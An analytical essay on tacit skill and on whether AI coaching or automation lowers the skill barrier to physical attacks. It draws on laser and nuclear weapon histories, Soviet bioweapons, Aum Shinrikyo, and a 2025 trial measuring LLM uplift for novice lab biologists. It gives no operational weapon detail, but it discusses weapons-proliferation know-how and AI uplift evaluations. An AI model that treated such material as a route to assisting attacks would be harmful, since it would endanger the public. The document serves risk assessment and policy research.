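# How automation of tacit skill changes who can carry out physical attacks

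## What is tacit skill, and what does it mean to automate it?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. A regular swimmer may be unable to explain how she stays afloat, and someone who has only read about swimming lacks her skill. The idea comes from philosophy and sociology, but it matters to security because some kinds of violence have long required practised skill in laboratory technique, machining metal, shooting or flying an aircraft. A would-be attacker without the skill had to spend a long time learning it or find somebody who already had it. Software that coaches beginners and machines that do the handwork could in principle remove that obstacle. Whether they do depends on what the skill consists of, and on whether a lack of skill was what prevented attacks.

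Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that people can write down and pass on without meeting, such as a recipe or a wiring diagram. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who call knowledge tacit when nobody has formulated it explicitly, adding that perhaps nobody can. Somebody can sit with an expert and record know-how that people merely haven't written down, but no manual will contain know-how that can't be put into words.

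### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's example was that people can pick a friend's face out of a million others but usually can't say how they do it. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) described how the British police tried to get round this with a slide file of 550 facial characteristics. A witness chose the eyes, lips and chin that looked most nearly right, and the police combined them into a portrait, which was still only one clue among others.

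Polanyi explained tacit skill in terms of attention. Skilled people rely on many small cues and movements while attending to the whole, so they aren't clearly aware of the cues themselves. A batter, for example, watches the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and she misses if she looks at the bat instead. Polanyi granted that a motion study can identify some of the movements and that this helps in training, but the learner still has to find the knack of coordinating them. He concluded that instructions succeed only to the extent that pupils work out for themselves what the words leave out. The same limit applies to any machine that works by giving advice.

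He also had a formula for riding a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle α, a rider moving at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v² / α

Cyclists don't ride by following the formula for balancing a bicycle. The sociologist Harry Collins pointed out that a robot with much faster reactions might, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) discusses his remark at length. So riders' inability to say how they balance may reflect a limit of humans but not of machines.

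### Three reasons why know-how stays unsaid

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit, and arrived at three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because someone is keeping it secret or an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. For example, a neighbour who lends out her flat may forget to mention that the boiler button needs two presses. In the 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of laser. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact. One difficulty was that an electrical lead had to be short, and some scientists made it short only because they were copying a laser that worked. Thornton objects that it is odd to call this knowledge, since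 apparently nobody knew it. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because nobody can get a fact from an expert who doesn't know it, though an experimenter can still discover it.

Somatic tacit knowledge resides in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Touch-typing is another, because a skilled typist slows down when she thinks about where the keys are. Collins holds that science can in principle describe such abilities and that engineers can build machines that match them, even if no human could use the description.

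Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in one. For example, people know not to walk too close to strangers, though nobody can write out the rule. Brushing against someone may cause alarm on an empty pavement but goes unnoticed on a crowded one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that people cannot make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he does not mean this as a prophecy.

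Not everyone accepts the third category. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, argues that Collins infers collective possession from evidence that only shows people interacting with one another. For the question of what machines can do, that dispute matters less than the prediction Collins attached to the category, which has held up only in part. Language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing now produce a great deal of text that suits its occasion, but they also get it wrong. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe a construction manager with fifteen years' experience who watched a model analyse a coordination problem and draft his reply in seconds. He objected that the reply wasn't in his voice and that people would know he hadn't written it.

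Collins argues that most real tasks involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge at once, and that they feel the same to the learner. It is therefore a mistake to label a whole trade "somatic" or "relational", and automation tends to reach a trade one part at a time. Collins suggests questioning experts to capture relational knowledge, and building robots or training neural networks to reproduce somatic knowledge. When a job depends on collective knowledge, designers must either leave it to people or change it so that it no longer requires that judgement.

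### The bread-making machine

In the late 1980s the Japanese firm Matsushita Electric sold the first bread-making machine for the home. *La máquina de hacer pan* (Mondaca, 2023) retells its history. The early prototypes baked poor bread and the developers couldn't work out why. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, suggested taking an expert as the model, and the team spent about a year studying the baker at the Osaka International Hotel. They saw that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trial and error, the engineers built a mechanism that reproduced the movement. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the story famous in 1995 as a case of tacit knowledge being made explicit and then built into a product.

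Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested that claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They relied on a distinction between two types of action. In a mimeomorphic action, copying the movements copies the action, as with pushing a button. In a polimorphic action the right movements change with the social context, so copying what somebody did last time may well go wrong. Collins later set the comparison out step by step, and in plainer words it looks like this:

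| Step | Master baker | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the kitchen | Judgement | User's judgement |
| Choosing recipe, size and crust | Judgement | User's judgement, from a short menu |
| Allowing for different ingredients and brands | Judgement | User's judgement |
| Deciding how good the loaf must be | Judgement | Designers' judgement |
| Picking up the ingredients | Fixed movements | User, fixed movements |
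| Measuring | Judgement, by eye | User, fixed movements with measuring cups |
| Setting the program and dough size | No such step | User, fixed movements |
| Mixing and kneading | Fixed movements | Machine |
| Shaping | Fixed movements | Machine |
| Baking | Fixed movements | Machine |

The machine took over three of the baker's nine actions. Its designers had to learn only the kneading movement from him, and they had to decide for every future owner what counts as an acceptable loaf. The owner supplies everything else, including the ordinary knowledge of what flour is and what a failed loaf looks like. Collins and Ribeiro therefore call the machine a social prosthesis, meaning that it works because the people around it make up for what it lacks. Collins illustrates this dependence by imagining the machine parachuted to a tribe in the Amazon.

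How hard a step is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. A motor can knead dough with little trouble, though a person needs practice to do it well. But someone using a bread machine still has to judge whether today's flour needs more water, which an experienced home cook does without thinking.

Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts the famous bread machine story. He says the flavour of bread depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, and that kneading doesn't affect it. If flavour was the problem, the engineers probably solved it by accident while making many other changes, then credited the twist. If kneading was the problem, the apprenticeship may have helped. Either way, he thinks the designers captured very little of the baker's skill. They replaced the baker's task with a different one that a machine could do, much as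 engineers achieved flight by restating the problem after copying birds had failed. Gourlay calls this deskilling, a change in tools or work that lets less skilled people do what only skilled people could do before.

The most useful reading of the case seems to be that people learn the skill slowly from a master, but a machine may never need an apprenticeship. The machine's range is narrower, though, because its owner can make only the loaves on its menu, while a baker can make whatever bread the occasion demands.

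Thornton's broader complaint is that Collins confuses a person's knowledge with the task the person performs, which would make human typing "less tacit" once a machine can type. The two are different, since someone who buys a bread machine can produce a loaf but knows no more about kneading than she did before. Her missing knowledge doesn't stop her from getting bread while the machine works, but it matters a great deal if the machine stalls halfway through.

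### Coaching, assistance and delegation

A machine can stand in for skill by coaching, by assistance or by delegation.

In coaching, the machine advises and the person does the work. A beginner might photograph her dough and ask a chatbot whether to keep kneading. Coaching best suits relational knowledge, which only needs to be told to someone. The person still has to do the work by hand and notice what is worth reporting. Rousse and Scapini illustrate the second difficulty with nurses. A novice works through a checklist of vital signs and scheduled medicines, while an experienced nurse sees a change in a patient's breathing or colour and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register anything. An adviser that relies on the novice's reports lacks that information, though a camera helps when the trouble is visible. Researchers have run trials to test how much coaching helps beginners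 in a laboratory.

In assistance, a machine does the hard part of a task and the person does the rest. The owner of a bread machine, for example, doesn't need a baker's manual skill, but she still has to prepare the ingredients as the machine requires, choose the settings and judge whether the bread is good enough. She also depends on the designers having anticipated her situation.

In delegation, the machine does the whole task. The person says what she wants and accepts or rejects the result. Rousse and Scapini describe an eight-year-old who used one AI system to write lyrics and another to compose and produce the music, and had a song on a streaming service within hours. They compare generative AI to an elevator that carries people past the floors where they would have learned the trade, and ask whether the passengers know what to do when they step out. Delegation requires no dexterity,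 but the person must still specify the goal properly and tell good work from bad, which people have usually learned by doing the work. Poor judgment does little harm with a song, but when a mistake is invisible until much later, the person who delegated may not find out that anything went wrong.

The three names describe a relation between a machine and a task, so which one applies depends on the size of the task. Using a bread machine is delegation if the task is kneading, assistance if it is making a loaf, and a minor convenience if it is running a bakery. A report that an AI system "can do" some step therefore leaves open how much of the whole project that step covers and who handles integration. Integration means making the separate stages work together, which is a different task from mastering each one.

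### Measuring the difference a machine makes

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with an AI system than comparable people do without it. To measure it, they recruit people, usually novices with little or no hands-on experience of the task as the study defines it. They randomly assign some to work with the AI system and the rest to work without it, then compare how many in each group succeed.

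Three figures can summarise the result. Write p₁ for the success rate with the AI system and p₀ for the rate without it. The gain is the difference p₁ − p₀, in percentage points. The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, p₁ / p₀. The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are successes divided by failures:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Two invented trials show how differently these behave.

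| | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 5 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| Success with AI | 10 in 100 | 80 in 100 |
| Gain | 5 points | 40 points |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Odds ratio | about 2.1 | 6 |

If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10% on a hard task and from 40% to 80% on an easier one, it doubles the rate on both, but 90 people in 100 still fail the hard task while most now succeed at the easier one. The odds ratio for the hard task is 10/90 divided by 5/95, or about 2.1. This is close to the risk ratio of 2 because almost everyone fails, so dividing by the number of failures is nearly the same as dividing by the whole group. For the easier task, the odds ratio is 80/20 divided by 40/60, which is 6, but people are only twice as likely to succeed, not six times. Risk ratios can also mislead because a high unaided success rate limits how large they can be. If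 60 in 100 people succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, however good the AI system is.

Chance also affects the results. If each invented group had 100 people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 28 to 52 points on the easier task and from about −2 to +12 points on the hard one. A trial of that size could miss a real doubling on the hard task, so an accurate report of "no significant difference" wouldn't establish that the AI system didn't help. The measured uplift also depends on the comparison group, because there is less room to improve on people who have a search engine and a good textbook than on people who have nothing.

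### Whether skill was the limit

Uplift on a task does not necessarily change who can complete a project. If a project has four stages and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each, independent of the others, her chance of finishing is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. An AI system that raises her chance at one stage to 80% doubles her chance of finishing, to about 5%. One that raises all four stages to 80% brings it to about 41%. If one stage needs a material she cannot get, her chance stays at zero however much the system helps with the others.

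Both expectations about automation are reasonable, and they rest on different beliefs about what has kept most people from carrying out attacks. If the limit was skill, a machine that coaches, assists or takes over makes more people capable, possibly many more. If it was something else, such as materials, money, organisation or the wish to attack, the same machine may change little. The limit could also differ between kinds of attack, and easing one limit can expose another. Past weapons programmes are the natural place to start looking for evidence, because some had the documents and materials and still ran into trouble.

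## Did lack of skill hold back past weapons programmes?

Outsiders usually learn about weapons programmes years later, from people who may have reasons to distort what happened. The evidence from Collins's study of laser builders is easier to judge. He interviewed them while they were still trying to build their lasers, and because a laser either produces a beam or doesn't, nobody could dispute whether they had succeeded.

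### Copying a laser

A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser in 1970, and *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the design reached seven British laboratories. Building one was a small job by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet professional scientists failed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with a growing number of journal articles to work from.

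Collins mapped twelve transfers of laser-building know-how between laboratories. In four of them, somebody moved to another laboratory for a long stay. The others relied mostly on visits and telephone calls, and scientists often had to go back for more help after a first attempt failed. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had already built a working laser. Collins twice heard of people who tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

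Some of the trouble came from concealment. Scientists who felt they were competing with one another would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. In other cases the laboratory giving the advice didn't understand its own device. One passed on equations for shaping a metal part and gave the impression that the part had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible, and Collins estimated that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had built a working laser after roughly filing the part to shape, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

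The banister rail counts against citing the study as proof that words aren't enough, because somebody could have written down that precision wasn't needed if anybody had known it. The same is true of the need for a short electrical lead. Much of the knowledge whose absence delayed the laser builders was therefore relational in Collins's later sense, meaning that nobody had stated it but somebody could have. Personal contact helped because nobody yet knew which details mattered, so copying everything was safest.

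Collins acknowledged that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything. He also thought the case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that few scientists had learned the relevant skills in training.

Even in open science, repeating a result can take decades. Western laboratories first repeated a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire in 1999, after some years of trying and about twenty years after the original. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

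### Uninventing the bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that building nuclear weapons takes skills that designers and machinists pass on in person. If everybody stopped building them for about two generations, those skills might die out. A country that wanted the bomb back would then have to go through something like the original invention again, even with the old drawings. This challenged the usual view that the bomb can't be uninvented because the physics will always be in textbooks. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

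Part of their evidence is that the first bomb-makers badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that about six people could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to go, saying the work would be too easy. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

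Some of that growth came from a decision to do additional work on the site, but some practical tasks also proved less simple than they had looked. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they knew how to handle tiny samples. When the physicists had to work outside their own field, their approach was too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist, gave them a feel for the problem. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists may have lacked only textbook knowledge from other disciplines, which isn't tacit. They think the history suggests otherwise, but the historians they relied on weren't asking that question.

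They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers by then had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they still depended on judgement. A recruit with a background in the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put all of this know-how into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

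The people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had a stake in whether weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. Many opponents of a ban on nuclear testing argued that only testing keeps designers' judgement sound, so it suited them to say that the work relies on skills nobody can write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise this, but point out that laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did computing specialists, who had some reason to talk up their programs. They couldn't avoid the fact that most interviewees had worked only on highly refined weapons, and that experience may not carry over to cruder ones.

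If drawings were enough, countries that had them should have built bombs quickly. These are the five best-documented national programmes, with dates from MacKenzie and Spinardi:

| Country | Start to first test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier successful team | Began by copying an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
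| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955–1964 | 9 | No | No |

All four later nuclear programmes took longer than the first, but their durations are poor evidence of how much skill mattered. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while other parts of the British state held on to skilled staff whom the bomb project wanted. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken.

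The amount of work needed to copy the bomb is better evidence. The Soviet team had a detailed drawing and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow. When Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said that Fuchs's information hadn't substantially reduced the experimental work. The British veterans wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work done at Los Alamos. In 1944, planners expected research on reactors and weapons together to need fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the weapons work alone occupied more than 1,000. The bomb the British tested differed from the one they had set out to copy. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype and then reneged, and Chinese scientists remembered the visiting Soviet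 weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

However, the first test in each of these countries seems to have worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this is hard to reconcile with the view that the skill is strictly local. The conspicuous early failures were at Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory that opened in 1952. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 review in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge. That may be right, but Livermore's designers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and new designs often fail even when experienced people make them.

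Iraq's nuclear programme comes closest to a test of whether a state can make up for a lack of skill by spending money. Outsiders know the programme unusually well because international inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had money, trained scientists, a thorough collection of published research, relevant software and a great deal of advanced foreign equipment. After some fifteen years it still had no bomb, and one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote called its "lack of skilled personnel" its Achilles heel. But Iraq also faced other obstacles, as Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981 and foreign authorities intercepted some of its purchases. Pakistan is a simpler case, if the reports are true. American officials said that China had given it a proven design, and that Pakistani engineers still took several years to master it.

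MacKenzie and Spinardi didn't offer this as reassurance. Later programmes know from the start that a bomb is possible, which the first one didn't, and they can draw on skills from the civilian nuclear industry. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they added that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent done so.

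Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, spend more and take longer. This fits the historical record better than the strong version of the uninvention argument does, since most states that persisted with their programmes succeeded.

Dennis also argues that the stock of tacit skill in a field shrinks as engineers build it into equipment, and this point matters more for automation. PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, once worked in a laboratory only if one of the technicians had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. But buyers still need people who can run what they buy. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons production system that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan reportedly promised to sell the country,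 and he thinks Libya would have been completely dependent on its supplier.

### Stepnogorsk

Lack of skill slowed the Soviet biological weapons programme even though the people who had the know-how and the people who needed it worked for the same state. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) describes a weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was meant to produce. The factory received detailed protocols and samples, but getting the weapon into production took five years. Its staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiment, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The paper reports that the people meant to produce a second Soviet weapon also failed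 until its originators came to help.

Lack of money or motive is unlikely to explain this, and the recipients were not amateurs. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a separate study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, similarly concluded that such a weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Soviet secrecy may have kept some information out of the documents. If so, concealment caused part of the gap, as it did with the lasers.

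The larger limit of the Stepnogorsk case is that the factory was trying to reproduce someone else's product for an army. Its five years of work show that professionals with detailed documents can still fall far short of that goal, but this doesn't provide an estimate for a small group that has its own goal and no original to match.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Such groups are rare. Researchers know most about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995. The cult had earlier tried to kill people with biological weapons but apparently harmed nobody. Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical programme because it had caused the casualties. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and several colleagues studied the biological programme by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row.

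*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, describes a cult with far more resources than most violent groups. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, though he lacked practical skill with the kind of organism the cult chose. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also stresses the cult's resources, dedicated people and strong motivation, and infers that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than many people had claimed. The cult's leaders killed people by other means during those years, so reluctance to kill doesn't explain the biological failure.

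That leaves skill, organisation and luck, and it is hard to tell from this case how much each mattered. Bleek thinks the failure had so many causes that fixing one would have left others. He also thinks it owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. The cult had a short attention span and little patience with technical problems, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, seems to have restarted the biological work in 1992 on a whim. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves. Ordinary followers staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for, which made them less likely to notice mistakes.

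Policing also mattered, mostly by accident. In autumn 1990 the police, who knew nothing of the weapons work, arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Three years later neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

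Aum's failure is weak evidence about other groups, because it is a single, unusual case. If one in four organisations as rich and determined as Aum would succeed, an observer who saw only one of them would still have a three in four chance of seeing it fail. Bleek himself warns against generalising from Aum, and he notes that the cult kept going after repeated failures. Danzig and his co-authors compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in a remark quoted in the publisher's announcement of their study (CNAS, 2011).

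### A lone attacker who succeeded

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argue that people who assess AI systems put too much trust in the need for tacit knowledge as a safeguard. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack without formal scientific training. On their reading, as summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, Breivik learned from what he found online and carried out the project alone, from planning to use. Written instructions didn't cover every problem he met, so he adapted to his circumstances and tried again when something went wrong, and this persistence made up for much of the training he lacked.

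They also challenge the concept of tacit skill. They define know-how as tacit only until somebody can express it in words. They divide what people call tacit skill into separate capabilities and argue that a person or a language model can put useful guidance about them into words. To support this, they held long conversations with three models released in 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task.

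The laser study partly supports their argument, since an adviser could mention details like the short lead and the undemanding metal part. It supports the argument less where the skill is manual. Their conversations with the models can't show how much manual skill matters, because they tested whether the models' statements were correct but not whether a beginner could have acted on them.

Breivik is a counterexample to the claim that difficult technical work always needs an apprenticeship, since he had no teacher and no team. But Brent and McKelvey chose the case because he succeeded, and people who try something similar and give up seldom leave a record, so the case doesn't show how often a determined beginner gets that far. Whether it applies to laboratory biology is also open to dispute. The closest cases there, Stepnogorsk and Aum, both suggest that hands-on training matters, though neither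 involved a lone individual.

### Know-how that no single person has

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would say that Brent and McKelvey define the problem too narrowly. In her account, tips that one scientist can pass to another in conversation are only a small part of tacit knowledge. She argued in 2012, in *Barriers to bioweapons*, that collecting the right information and expertise doesn't guarantee success. Her 2026 article applies this argument to AI and notes that people have issued the warning now made about AI for one new technology after another since the 1980s.

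She describes this knowledge as held separately by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals build up theirs over years of practice. Some of it is unconscious and passes to a colleague only through long side-by-side work, possibly without either of them noticing. A team develops know-how that no member has in full, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. An organisation's knowledge lies in its habits of reasoning and the way it arranges work, which can help people learn from one another or stop them from doing so. An AI adviser that answers one person's questions can supply, at most, part of the individual knowledge. Even then, she argues, a user without some grounding in the subject can't tell when the advice is wrong, and correct advice still needs adjusting to local conditions.

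Her other objection is that assessments usually look at the earliest stage of a weapons project. Later stages need different skills, and a mistake in one stage can ruin work that went well in another. She considers integrating the stages a central obstacle, in addition to the cumulative chance of failure across them. She says the American and Soviet programmes both sometimes lost material at intermediate stages despite having experts for each.

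This argument is persuasive about large programmes, but it's less clear that it covers small ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that no single individual can have all the forms of tacit knowledge, and that all of them are needed to replicate or adapt past work. That seems right about a Soviet factory, but a person working alone has no specialists to coordinate and no team whose shared know-how could be lost. Breivik did handle the integration of his own project, but he had to be competent at every part of it, with nobody to catch his errors. Whether integration gets easier or harder as a project shrinks probably depends on the project, and neither side has enough cases to settle the question.

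Secrecy makes it even harder to tell how much a lack of skill held past programmes back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that most covert programmes begin with little relevant expertise and then, to avoid detection, organise themselves in ways that hinder learning. Their members can't consult outsiders freely or hire openly. She also notes that in the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum programmes, an approaching inspection or police activity could lead people to stop work, move equipment or destroy documents. Some of what looks like a shortage of skill may therefore be an effect of secrecy. This matters for AI because someone who consults a chatbot doesn't have to reveal the plan to a colleague, although the company that runs the chatbot may be watching.

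Motive also complicates the history. Historians can study only those who tried, and presumably an enormous number of people had enough skill but never wanted to attack anyone. Skill still mattered among those who did try, since the lack of it delayed well-funded organisations by years. But most of the good evidence concerns states, and the evidence on individuals and small groups comes from a handful of cases that nobody selected systematically.

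More historical research is unlikely to settle the dispute between Brent and McKelvey and their critics. But researchers can test one disputed point, whether written or spoken advice can get an untrained person through practical laboratory work. They can give beginners harmless versions of the tasks and see which ones they can complete, as one team did in a laboratory trial in 2025.

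## Can an AI adviser teach a beginner laboratory technique?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial that gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks in molecular biology. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Most experts had expected AI to help much more.

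### Eight weeks without a teacher

No participant in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so "novice" here means new to laboratory work but not necessarily to the subject. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers told participants what to produce and gave them safety training but no technical instruction. Participants had to find a method, work out which equipment to use and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The five tasks were measuring very small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence because together they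 resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The 76 people in the internet group could search the web, watch videos, and read discussion forums without posting in them. The organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. The 77 people in the AI group had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two new models added as the companies released them. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add, which removed one possible reason for a poor result. Both groups had already taken a four-hour course in using AI.

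The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The share of people who succeeded at each task was as follows:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
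| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Excluding people who stopped coming can distort a trial if AI affects who stays, but similar numbers were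 excluded from each group, 13 with AI and 12 without. A bigger reason for caution is that this was one of several comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will appear significant by chance.

Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test they had planned. The estimate also applies to a single task, not a whole project.

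The researchers also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Those leads are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones. The results do suggest that the models helped participants get started, but it is unknown whether more time would have let them finish.

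### Nine successes out of 153

A trial is most informative when a fair number of people succeed and a fair number fail. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the work was much harder for beginners than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested, and only nine people finished.

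If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, about 12% of the AI group would have finished, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or nine or ten people instead of five. A few people doing unusually well or badly could hide a gap of that size. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need at least 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, even with the more lenient one-sided test.

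The trial is therefore good evidence against the effect its designers planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal in a population much larger than the trial's 153 participants.

The successes were also concentrated in a few people. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have managed both. Five did in the internet group and four in the AI group. Multiplying average success rates across the stages of a project, as in the earlier four-stage example, therefore understates an unusually able person's chances. A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted who in the internet group would succeed at growing cells. The able minority probably matters more for security than the average participant, but a trial of this size includes too few of them to show how AI affects their performance.

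### Why the participants preferred video

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images to a model. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some of the skills involved, such as keeping work sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to demonstrate than to describe.

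Collins's laser builders picked up unstated details by copying a working laser, and a video lets a beginner do some of that copying without meeting the expert. A chatbot can only pass on what people have written down or what it can infer from the question. But the participants' preference for video is weaker evidence than it looks. They could choose among several models, which may have split the vote for chatbots. They also reported what felt helpful, which may differ from what raised their success rate.

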